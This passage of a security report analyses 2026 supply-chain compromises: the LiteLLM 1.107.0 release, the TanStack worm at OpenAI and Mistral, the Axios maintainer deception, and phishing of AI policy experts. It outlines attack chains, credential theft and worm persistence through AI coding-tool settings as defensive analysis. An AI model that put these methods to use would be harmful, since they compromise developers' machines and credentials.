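*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's final account of the October compromise. It replaces earlier updates that were partly wrong. One error, which PyTorchKR repeated, was the theory that the attacker had found a GitHub token in a LiteLLM server's logs.

The chain began on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public LiteLLM repository. The key gave access to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system that ran coding agents and let them submit proposed changes to GitHub. LiteLLM noticed the mistake quickly and overwrote the commit, the recorded change that had added the file. It also listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

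Overwriting a commit hides it from people who look at the repository later, but it doesn't remove copies that others have already made, and GitHub can keep the old commit available to anyone who knows its identifier. The only reliable remedy for a published key is to revoke it, but LiteLLM's key still worked four and a half months later.

On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform, an experimental tool, and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to submit changes, but one with very limited rights would have been enough. LiteLLM had instead used a token from the personal account of its GitHub organisation's owner, which in practice gave the attacker control of every repository.

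Two-factor authentication did not help because the token came from GitHub's command-line program, which stores it after the user has logged in with a password and a second factor. GitHub then treats anyone who holds the token as having passed both checks. Wang notes that such tokens also bypass the extra confirmation that GitHub's website requires before sensitive changes.

Shortly after 22:11 UTC that evening, the attacker added code to temporary branches of two internal repositories. The code made LiteLLM's pipeline send out the secrets available to it, including tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker used other stolen tokens to enter several internal systems, and mainly looked there for more keys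 to AI providers.

With three people's tokens, the attacker could make a change under one name and approve it under another. The malicious release came eleven days later.

### Version 1.107.0

The first plan was to slip a change into the release repository so that it would build LiteLLM from a different source. This failed because LiteLLM had heavily restricted approvals on that repository, and the two engineers' tokens were not enough to get the change approved.

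The attacker fell back on the owner's token, which was more likely to attract attention. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the attacker used it to override the protections and point the release process at a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`. The real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`, and a person glancing at the change could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office must approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get fixes out more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

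Wang correctly points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. But the attacker seems to have preferred actions that looked ordinary in the logs, and changing the rule would have stood out.

The events of the next few hours, in UTC, were as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
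| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes replacing or removing the Docker images |

The package appeared at 4:39 a.m. California time. LiteLLM says the Docker images took longer to remove because it had to wake the people who had access to them.

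The new malware again used a `.pth` file to start whenever Python did. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a second component that also ran at every start and gave the attacker continuing access to the machine. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the stealer took browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys from the gateway's database, as well as the usual cloud credentials and SSH keys.

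PyTorchKR told victims to delete the malicious files before using pip to install a clean version, because pip is a Python program and running it first could start the malware again.

This time users of the official Docker images were exposed, because the attacker controlled the process that built them. Several affected images had general tags such as `latest`, so a company could receive one without asking for version 1.107.0. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's separate private release were safe.

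Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, or about 470 a minute, compared with about 800 a minute in March. The lower rate may mean that more users were pinning versions or delaying updates by October, but the evidence is weak because the two figures come from different organisations and do not include Docker images. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

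The October attacker remains unidentified. The attack used a `.pth` file and targeted cloud credentials, as TeamPCP's did, but researchers had published the details in March and anyone could have copied them.

### Why the March repairs did not stop October

| Control | What it would have done in March | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for scans and releases | Kept the altered Trivy away from the publishing token | The attacker entered with an owner's rights and could change the pipeline itself |
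| Pinned tools | Kept out the new version of Trivy | No altered tool was involved |
| Trusted Publishing | Left no permanent PyPI token to steal | The trusted workflow published the malware |
| Signing | Exposed a Docker image that did not come from LiteLLM's pipeline | LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Restricted release repository | Separated releases from ordinary code changes | It blocked the first attempt, then the owner's token switched the restrictions off |

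The March repairs were designed to stop an outsider with a stolen publishing credential or a compromised tool, and they worked well against that kind of attacker. The restricted repository even stopped someone who held two maintainers' tokens. But an owner could switch the controls off, and an experimental system held the owner's token.

After October, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with a signing method that needs no permanent key, but the new method would not have revealed that a release was malicious if LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it.

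In a later post, LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the malware, and discusses why its earlier hardening had not prevented this. It immediately removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers. The security company Trail of Bits has since reviewed the code in a programme run with OpenAI, and LiteLLM has opened a private registry that gives customers the most serious security fixes before it publishes them. Both measures are worthwhile, but they address flaws in LiteLLM's software, and the October attacker did not use such a flaw.

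### The earliest point at which LiteLLM could have stopped each attack

Either of two easy measures would have stopped the March attack. Pinning Trivy to a known good copy would have kept the altered scanner out of LiteLLM's pipeline. Even if it had entered, keeping the publishing token out of the scanner's environment would have prevented the theft.

**The earliest reliable control against the October compromise was to revoke the master key on 27 May.** This would have ended the attack chain on the day it began, 136 days before the attacker used the key. It required no new technology, and LiteLLM had already identified the key as one it needed to revoke. A scan that rejects secrets before they reach a public repository could have acted slightly earlier, but such scans rely on recognising what a secret looks like and can miss an unusual one.

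Limiting the GitHub token would arguably have been the more valuable control, even though it comes later in the chain. Revoking credentials works only if somebody notices the leak and then completes the process. A limited token would have reduced the damage from any break-in at the Agent Platform, including one through an unknown software flaw. The platform could have used its own account, with permission to propose changes to a few repositories but not to approve them or alter workflows. The attacker could then have submitted suspicious changes for LiteLLM's engineers to review, but could not have used that token to take over the release process.

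The office device was a much weaker safeguard against someone with an owner's rights. Keeping the rule might have delayed the release or forced the attacker to make another visible change. For the rule to have stopped the attack, LiteLLM would have needed to prevent any owner from changing it alone, for instance by requiring the device for any change to it.

That morning, the attacker began overriding the release repository's protections 91 minutes before the malicious package appeared. Such overrides should be rare in a well-run project, and an alarm that woke someone at three in the morning in California could still have prevented the release. Waiting even one day before installing new versions would have protected users in both March and October, because PyPI quarantined the packages within hours.

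## The TanStack worm of May 2026 at OpenAI and Mistral

On 11 May 2026, seven weeks after TeamPCP uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a worm started spreading from packages in TanStack, a set of free libraries for building web applications. A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, and this one could publish malicious packages by itself. Security companies attribute it to TeamPCP too. It infected two employees' computers at OpenAI and one developer's at the French AI company Mistral. OpenAI had to replace the certificates that show its apps are genuine, and malware went out to Mistral's users under Mistral's name.

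### How a package worm spreads

An npm package can include scripts that run during installation. Many packages need them for setup, but they also let a malicious package run code with all of a developer's access as soon as the developer installs it.

A package worm uses stolen publishing credentials immediately to spread, whereas an ordinary credential stealer sends what it finds to its operators, who decide later how to use it. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, describes how the TanStack worm spread. The worm searched the machine for an npm publishing token, looked up in the registry which packages the token's owner maintained, and published a new version of each with a copy of itself inside. Any package maintainer who installed one of those versions could then pass it on.

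npm can require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, before it accepts a release. The worm therefore looked for tokens that their owners had exempted from this check, as maintainers often do so that automated jobs can publish without a person present. Inside a build pipeline it could instead ask npm for publishing rights in the pipeline's name.

How far such a worm spreads depends on how many packages its victims publish. Infecting a maintainer of thirty packages can create thirty new sources of infection. If a developer publishes none, the worm can't spread further through them, but the attackers still get their cloud keys.

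The method was eight months old by then. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the incident-response company Sygnia dates the first worm in the series, Shai-Hulud, to September 2025. In Sygnia's cases, attackers usually began by phishing the maintainer of a popular package or exploiting a weakness in its release workflow. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the campaign that reached TanStack, which its makers called Mini Shai-Hulud, had been active since 29 April 2026 and had already hit packages related to the business-software company SAP. The malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, which also spread through their victims' packages, came out on 30 April.

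### How the attacker got the right to publish

TanStack's *Postmortem*, published on the day of the attack, traces the break-in to a pull request, or proposed change, from a stranger. On 10 May the attacker made a fork, a personal copy of TanStack's main repository, and named it `configuration` to make it harder to find in a search for forks. The next morning the attacker opened the pull request from the fork, supposedly to simplify part of the build.

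TanStack's ordinary tests did not run on the attacker's code because GitHub required a maintainer to approve them first. But another workflow measured how each proposed change would affect the size of the finished library. It used `pull_request_target`, the same risky trigger as the Ultralytics workflow. This trigger skips the approval, so the workflow fetched the attacker's code and ran it.

The person who wrote the workflow had seen the danger and tried to contain it by separating the measuring job from the job that posted comments and giving it permission only to read the repository. But GitHub's build cache used its own credential, which those permissions did not affect. When the measuring job ended at 11:29 UTC, it saved 1.1 gigabytes of files to the cache, including the attacker's, under the label that the release workflow would look for next. Two minutes later the attacker removed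 all the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch.

Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted a harmless fix from somebody else. This started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's program.

TanStack used Trusted Publishing, so there was no permanent npm token to steal. The attacker's program instead read the release job's short-lived identity token (an OIDC token) from the memory of the process that ran the job and used it to publish directly to npm. The attacker had copied the memory-reading script word for word from a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a tool for GitHub pipelines, and left in a comment crediting its source.

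A second accepted change started a second release run, with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the two runs published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. The workflow's own publishing step ran in neither case because the tests had failed.

TanStack argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the risky trigger, the shared cache and the readable token. That seems right, and either of the two changes GitHub made in June would have stopped the attack. But neither change helps once malicious code is running in a release workflow, where any program can still try to use the job's permission to publish.

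TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders, including a researcher who posted a full analysis on GitHub at about 19:50 and alerted npm. The project had no alarm for releases its maintainers had not intended. It considers itself lucky that the attacker's files broke the tests, since a quieter attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages was also slow, because npm does not let maintainers delete a version if other packages depend on it. For nearly all of the 42 packages, TanStack could only mark the bad versions as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

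TanStack has since restricted changes to its workflows to core maintainers and limited what its pipeline can do with the cache, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*. The maintainers also discussed closing the project to pull requests from outsiders but could not agree, because many future maintainers start with a pull request.

### Why the malicious packages had valid attestations

The 84 versions had provenance attestations that passed every check. They met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a set of standards for protecting builds from tampering. Kurmi explains that the malware made the attestations itself. It used the stolen identity token to get a short-lived signing certificate from Sigstore, the public signing service that npm uses, then signed a statement naming TanStack's repository, main branch, release workflow and the run in progress.

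All of this was accurate, but it gave no sign that the attacker had hijacked the run.

The TanStack worm was new in that it could generate valid attestations, so every infected pipeline with the right permissions could produce malicious packages that carried them. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* calls the valid attestations a security first, which is true only in this narrow sense, since Ultralytics 8.3.41 had carried one in December 2024. Kurmi more carefully claims that this was the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

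A suspicious user could still have found signs of tampering. The attestation pointed to a failed run whose publishing step had been skipped. One package had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes, mostly because of a single file of scrambled code that was not on the package's list of contents. TanStack suggests checking that a release came from the expected step of the expected workflow, which would have caught this attack.

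### The Mistral packages

The worm soon spread beyond TanStack to packages from the automation company UiPath, the search project OpenSearch and Guardrails AI, whose library checks the output of language models. The totals vary by source and date. Aikido Security found 373 malicious versions under 169 package names, while SafeDep found 404 versions of 170 npm packages and two affected packages on PyPI, according to *Mistral AI SDK, TanStack Router hit in npm software supply chain attack*. None of these figures is a count of victims. When TanStack published its postmortem, it did not know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions of its packages.

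Mistral was both a victim and a source of infection. The attackers published malicious versions of its SDKs, the libraries that programmers use to connect their software to Mistral's models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device and reports no effect on the company's infrastructure. It describes two sets of packages:

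| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases | Nine versions of three packages | `mistralai` 2.4.6 |
| Uploaded (UTC) | 11 May, between 22:00 and 23:00 | 12 May, between 00:00 and 01:00 |
| Removed (UTC) | 12 May, between 01:00 and 02:00 | 12 May, between 03:00 and 04:00 |
| Effect | None, because the code called a file that was missing | Stole credentials on Linux when a program loaded the library |

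The npm copies did not work, which suggests that the worm published them automatically and nobody tested them. The PyPI version did work, downloading a second program and running it in the background under a file name borrowed from `transformers`, one of the most widely used machine learning libraries. A Linux machine at an AI company could easily have a legitimate file with a similar name.

Unlike the TanStack releases, `mistralai` 2.4.6 could not be traced to the project's release process. Mistral's repository contained no version 2.4.6, no matching code change and no run of the release workflow, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026). Mistral normally released through Trusted Publishing, but this upload bypassed it. An installer that required each project's usual provenance would have rejected this package but accepted all 84 malicious TanStack versions.

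The advisories do not identify the credential used for the PyPI upload, but it was most likely a publishing token on the infected developer's device. Ultralytics had made the same mistake by leaving an old token active when it adopted Trusted Publishing.

A few days later, an account using TeamPCP's name offered for sale about five gigabytes of what it said was Mistral's internal code, including projects for training and running models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* gives the price as no more than $25,000. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had accessed a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services, user data or research environments. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence that the files were authentic.

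Mistral's confirmation makes it plausible that some code was stolen, and it goes further than the company's advisory, which mentions only the developer's device. The seller's description is much weaker evidence. Training code from a leading AI company should be worth more than $25,000, so the files may have been less valuable than advertised, though the seller may also have set a low price to sell them quickly.

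### Two computers at OpenAI

OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* on 13 May 2026, two days after the malicious releases. The worm infected two employees' devices and then accessed some of the internal code repositories they could open. OpenAI confirmed that the worm took "limited credential material" from those repositories and concluded that no other code or information was affected. The company isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm.

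The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Computers and phones use these to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Someone with the matching private keys could make a fake ChatGPT app that passed this check, so the theft from two employees could have led to attacks on OpenAI's users. OpenAI does not say that the attackers took the keys, but it treated them as exposed and began to re-sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android.

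Only macOS users had to act. OpenAI told them to update by 12 June, when it would revoke the old certificate and macOS would start to block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it. Revoking it immediately would have blocked genuine copies too. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on notarization, Apple's check on each app before macOS will open it without a warning. New notarizations under the old certificate were blocked, so a fake app would have failed to open unless the user deliberately overrode the protection. The delay was a sensible compromise, and OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

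OpenAI reported no evidence of any of the following:

- access to user data, or harm to production systems or intellectual property;
- changes to its published software;
- malware signed with its certificates;
- use of the stolen credentials, or further access by the attackers.

OpenAI also said that customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected. The finding about signed malware is strongest for macOS, because notarization leaves records and OpenAI reviewed all of those tied to its old certificates. On Windows, someone with a signing key can sign a program without submitting it to anyone, so there is no equivalent record to search. The other findings come from the company's own investigation two days into the incident.

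After an earlier incident involving a library called Axios, OpenAI had begun to phase in new settings for installing packages on employees' machines. One of these, `minimumReleaseAge`, makes the installer ignore versions published too recently. The two infected devices did not have the settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download, which is credible because researchers had exposed the malicious TanStack packages within about half an hour of their release.

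The new controls also included software to check the provenance of packages. That check alone would probably not have helped, because the TanStack packages had valid provenance. The delay would have protected the two employees without anybody having to recognise the malware.

The certificates were exposed because OpenAI kept its signing keys in code repositories, not because of unlucky timing. Malware on the computer of anyone who can read a repository can also read the keys stored there. If OpenAI had used a separate signing service that signs approved releases without exposing the key, the same infection would still have leaked some credentials, but millions of people would not have needed to update their apps.

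Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, also lost control of part of its GitHub environment through the TanStack attack and then received a ransom demand. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders did not reach customers' production systems, and that Grafana Labs gave Mandiant access to its logs for an independent check.

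### Malware that stays in developers' tools

Uninstalling the malicious package did not remove the worm. According to Kurmi, it added an instruction to Claude Code's settings that reran the malware at the start of every session. A similar entry in VS Code, a code editor, ran it whenever the developer opened the project folder. Both programs offer these features for legitimate setup tasks, and few people check the files that control them. The worm also installed a background service that survived restarts and kept watching for GitHub tokens.

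The worm searched more than 100 file locations for secrets. It looked for the usual cloud keys, but also searched the settings of AI coding tools, cryptocurrency wallets, messaging apps and command histories, where developers sometimes leave passwords. In GitHub's pipelines it could read every secret available to the job. It sent some of the stolen data through the network of Session, a legitimate private messaging service that company firewalls were unlikely to block. It also hid stolen data in GitHub commits under the name "claude", with an invented address unconnected to Anthropic's model.

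The worm created a new npm token with a warning in its description that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer, and the malware contained code to do so. Kurmi therefore advises victims to disconnect the machine and copy its disk before revoking anything. According to heise, Socket advised replacing all secrets immediately, starting with npm tokens. Kurmi's order is safer for an infected machine because isolating a laptop takes a few minutes, and that delay matters less than losing the files and evidence on it.

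Sygnia found that some victims used their own infected packages internally, so a freshly rebuilt system could install the worm again. IntelFusions reports that Sygnia advises rebuilding the whole pipeline from trusted sources as well as deleting the infected package.

### Later worms in 2026

In early August a worm called ChainDrop infected packages with a combined two billion installations a month, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). The Russian-language report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages. Aikido's package count, reported in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, is about three times as high. The attackers started with the release workflow of keyv, a small storage library with 154 million downloads a week, and again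 published through the project's own Trusted Publishing. ChainDrop hid in the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, as its predecessor had, and also in those of GitHub Copilot. It fetched its instructions from the public Ethereum blockchain, where nobody can take them down.

In late August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator for web developers. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance, so the trick used in May still worked.

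Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. npm's scanners had missed it, although known malware should be the easiest kind to detect. In October Shai-Hulud infected the official npm package of Tensorlake, which makes infrastructure for AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, warns that revoking a stolen key could again trigger the malware to destroy the victim's files.

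## Deceiving developers: the Axios maintainer, fake recruiters and impersonated colleagues

The TanStack attackers got in through a workflow flaw, without having to win anyone's trust. Six weeks earlier, another group had broken into Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, by deceiving its maintainer over about two weeks. Tricking a person into giving access or running something harmful is called social engineering. In 2026, attackers also used it against job applicants and policy experts.

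### A fake company and a fake update

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, described how he was approached in a post-mortem quoted in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. Someone contacted him posing as a company's founder, having copied the founder's likeness and the company's identity. They invited him to a Slack workspace whose channels contained what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts. The workspace also had profiles, which Saayman presumes were fake, of the company's team and other open-source maintainers.

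The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams call in which several people seemed to be taking part. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that lets someone else control a computer.

Meeting software often needs an update just as a call begins, and it is awkward to keep a group waiting. Over two weeks, Saayman had also seen evidence that the company was real, but all of it came from the attackers.

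The Axios maintainer's npm account had two-factor authentication. On the morning of the attack, he could not explain how anyone had got past it and suspected a stolen recovery code, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). In his later post-mortem, he blamed a trojan on his computer, which is a better explanation. Two-factor authentication protects only the login itself, so malware on a computer that is already logged in can use the open session or copy the token that identifies it to the website.

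The same campaign targeted other people who maintain software for Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside a browser. According to SecurityWeek, they included Feross Aboukhadijeh, the head of the security company Socket, and several of its engineers. Hackread's *UNC1069 Targets Node.js Maintainers via Fake LinkedIn, Slack Profiles* describes attackers who posed as recruiters or podcast hosts and spent weeks building rapport before sending a link to a fake meeting site. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers who came forward had not been fooled. But the attackers did succeed with the maintainer of Axios, which has about 100 million downloads a week.

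### Three hours on npm

Datadog found that the source code of the malicious Axios version 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0. The important change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, named to resemble the well-known crypto-js. Axios never used it, but npm installed it along with Axios and automatically ran its setup script, which downloaded a trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux. The script then deleted itself and replaced the file that had launched it with a clean one, so a developer who looked in the folder afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

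Saayman's and Datadog's timelines together give the following sequence, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | A first version of plain-crypto-js appears on npm |
| 30 March, 23:59 | The attackers publish a version with the malicious script |
| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish Axios 1.14.1 and label it the latest version |
| About 01:00 | They publish Axios 0.30.4, for users of the older series |
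| 01:38 | DigitalBrainJS, another maintainer, starts work on a warning for users |
| 02:19 to 03:00 | Kurmi of StepSecurity reports the attack on GitHub three times, and the attackers delete the first two reports |
| 03:15 | npm removes the malicious versions, by Saayman's account |
| 04:08 | Saayman acknowledges the compromise |

Datadog puts the removal at about 03:40, but either way the packages were available for around three hours. DigitalBrainJS could not end the attack sooner because Saayman's account had higher permissions than his, so anyone who controlled it could undo a fix and he could not lock it out. He had to contact npm, which removed the packages and revoked the project's tokens.

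Axios had adopted Trusted Publishing for its main release series, but npm still accepted version 1.14.1 directly from Saayman's account. An installer that required the project's usual provenance would have rejected it. The same check would have been less useful against 0.30.4, because the older series still relied on a permanent publishing token.

Mistakes in the malware probably limited the damage. In containers and build pipelines, the Linux trojan sent its operators a list of files and then crashed. The Windows trojan set itself to start at every login but never ran its main program, although the attackers could have supplied a working copy later. Datadog reports no such fault in the macOS version.

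### The attribution to North Korea

*North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, Google's name for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2018. The trojan was an improved version of WAVESHAPER, a backdoor Google had already tied to the group. Both versions contacted their operators in the same way, identified themselves with the same unusual browser name and stored files in the same temporary folders. The attackers' server also had connections to a VPN node that UNC1069 had used before.

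Another group could imitate one of these features, but the combination is hard to explain unless the attackers had access to UNC1069's tools and servers. Saayman also recognised the approach from an earlier Google report on the group. Datadog considers the attack unrelated to TeamPCP, which had compromised LiteLLM a week earlier.

Amazon, which had already linked a surge of poisoned packages to North Korea, has set out its reasoning in AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.) It attributes four compromises to one group, which other security companies call Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff:

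- typo-crypto, in March 2025, a little-used package that AWS thinks served as a test;
- debug and chalk, two very popular packages, in September 2025;
- Axios, in March 2026.

The group deceived a trusted maintainer in both the debug and chalk attack and the Axios attack. According to Wiz, the debug and chalk attack alone affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

AWS has only medium confidence in the attribution, which seems right. Part of its case is that all the attacks used tampered npm packages and installation scripts, but many unrelated attacks do too. The reused code and the attackers' server addresses are better evidence.

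### The malicious Axios in OpenAI's signing workflow

On 31 March, one of OpenAI's build workflows downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the company used this workflow to sign its macOS apps, including ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and to the material OpenAI used for notarization, Apple's check on apps.

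OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely not" stolen the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the pipeline supplied the certificate to the job, the order of the job's steps and other factors it did not name. Presumably the certificate was not yet available when the malware ran, or the job ended before the malware could steal it.

The trojan's design makes it unlikely that the certificate was stolen. At first it sent out only lists of files and details of the machine, then checked for instructions from its operators once a minute. To take the certificate, an operator would have had to notice the new connection and send the right command before the job finished. Theft was still possible, so OpenAI sensibly treated the certificate as stolen. It issued new versions of the apps, gave Mac users until 8 May to update and arranged for Apple to refuse new notarizations under the old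 certificate. A review of past notarizations found nothing unexpected.

The company blames a misconfigured workflow. One of its ready-made steps was identified by a movable tag instead of a hash, and the workflow set no minimum age for new packages. The missing minimum age was probably the more important mistake. Pinning the step to a hash would have frozen its own code, but such a step can still fetch new packages each time it runs. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out a version that npm removed after three hours.

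OpenAI then sped up its work to introduce this delay and further protect its pipeline's credentials, but not in time to stop the TanStack worm.

### XZ Utils and the patient contributor

The attacker in the XZ Utils case, which came to light in March 2024, built a reputation from nothing rather than taking over an existing one, as the Axios attackers did with Saayman's. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. An account called Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and did useful work for more than two years, while other accounts pressed the overstretched volunteer in charge to accept more help. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases and put a backdoor into two of them. The backdoor could have let its makers into Linux servers, but Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay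 to XZ Utils before the new versions had reached most servers.

AWS directly links XZ Utils to the later npm attacks, since in each case the attackers used a good reputation to gain a single moment of access. It also reports that some attackers publish a useful package and behave like ordinary maintainers for weeks or months. But building a reputation from scratch and deceiving an established maintainer call for different defences. Vetting newcomers might have exposed Jia Tan, but it would not have protected Axios, because Saayman was who he claimed to be.

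### Job interviews with malware in the test

A fake recruiter has less work to do, because job applicants expect to run a stranger's code. The recruiter offers an attractive job and sends a small take-home programming project, as real employers do. Completing it requires running the code, and the malware is either in the project or in a package it installs. An applicant who does the test on a work laptop also exposes their current employer's keys, and may be reluctant to tell that employer how it happened.

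Microsoft reports that North Korean groups, including Sapphire Sleet, prepare by studying job advertisements to learn a role's vocabulary and required skills, and the tools people in the industry use. The reverse trick, in which North Koreans get hired under false names, requires different defences.

In June 2026, UNK_DeadDrop, a group that is probably North Korean, sent developers fake coding tasks to steal cryptocurrency, according to *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026). *North Korean hackers are at it again* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the group targeted hundreds of people.

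PolinRider, another campaign with links to North Korea, has spread much further because it also spreads through its victims' projects. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes fake hiring sites, such as AccuraSoftHire and HuntRole, that give developers infected take-home tests. Once installed, the malware looks for programs such as VS Code, Cursor and GitHub Desktop and tampers with the ones the developer uses most. It also steals the developer's GitHub tokens and uses them to add malicious code to every project it can.

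The malware hides these changes by rewriting a commit that the developer has already made, as ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) explains. It keeps the original author, message and date, then overwrites the project's history on GitHub with the altered version, so somebody who looks through the list of recent changes sees nothing new.

The security company Apiiro found the malware in 7,609 repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts, most of them run by individual developers. More than a quarter of the repositories, 2,040, were hit between 27 October and 6 November 2026. These counts don't measure how many people were infected, because some of the repositories may have no users, while one popular project could infect thousands of people.

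In November SafeDep found a new Python version of the malware in 375 repositories. It sometimes hides in `conftest.py`, a file that Python's most popular testing tool loads automatically, so a developer can start the malware by running a project's tests. SafeDep found no sign that this version had reached PyPI or npm. That is less reassuring for machine learning than for other fields, because researchers often copy code directly from each other's GitHub pages instead of installing it from a registry.

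Most known campaigns of this kind aim to steal cryptocurrency, and there is little public evidence that fake recruiters have singled out AI laboratories. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes Google's most recent case, which also involved cryptocurrency organisations, in North America and Europe. But malware that collects a developer's tokens takes whatever it finds, and OpenAI's experience with Axios shows that an AI company can be exposed without being the target.

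### The messages from "Anthropic" and the White House

A campaign that became public at the start of October 2026 focused on people who shape AI policy rather than on developers. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to TA419, a group that the security company considers aligned with China. Proofpoint bases this on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations.

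In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. From July it sent emails in the names of Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who once worked at the State Department. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that these emails invited experts to join an invented policy panel or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls.

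The first message was harmless. If the expert replied, the group sent either an infected file or a link to what looked like a shared document on Microsoft's OneDrive. The linked page, described by Woollacott (2026) in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, drew an imitation browser window inside the real one, with a Microsoft login form in it. A careful user who checked the address in the imitation window would have been reassured. The page passed everything the victim typed to the real Microsoft site, so the login succeeded and the group obtained the password, the one-time code and the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in.

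The messages went to fewer than ten experts on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concludes that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes policy rather than steal technology. Although a think-tank analyst's mailbox would not give an attacker access to a training cluster, it may contain years of correspondence with laboratory staff, and a message sent from it would be far more convincing than one from an invented address.

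In May 2024 Chinese-speaking hackers also emailed malware to fewer than ten people with ties to a single leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). (This Axios is a news site unrelated to the library.) Proofpoint discovered that campaign too.

### Login keys and stolen sessions

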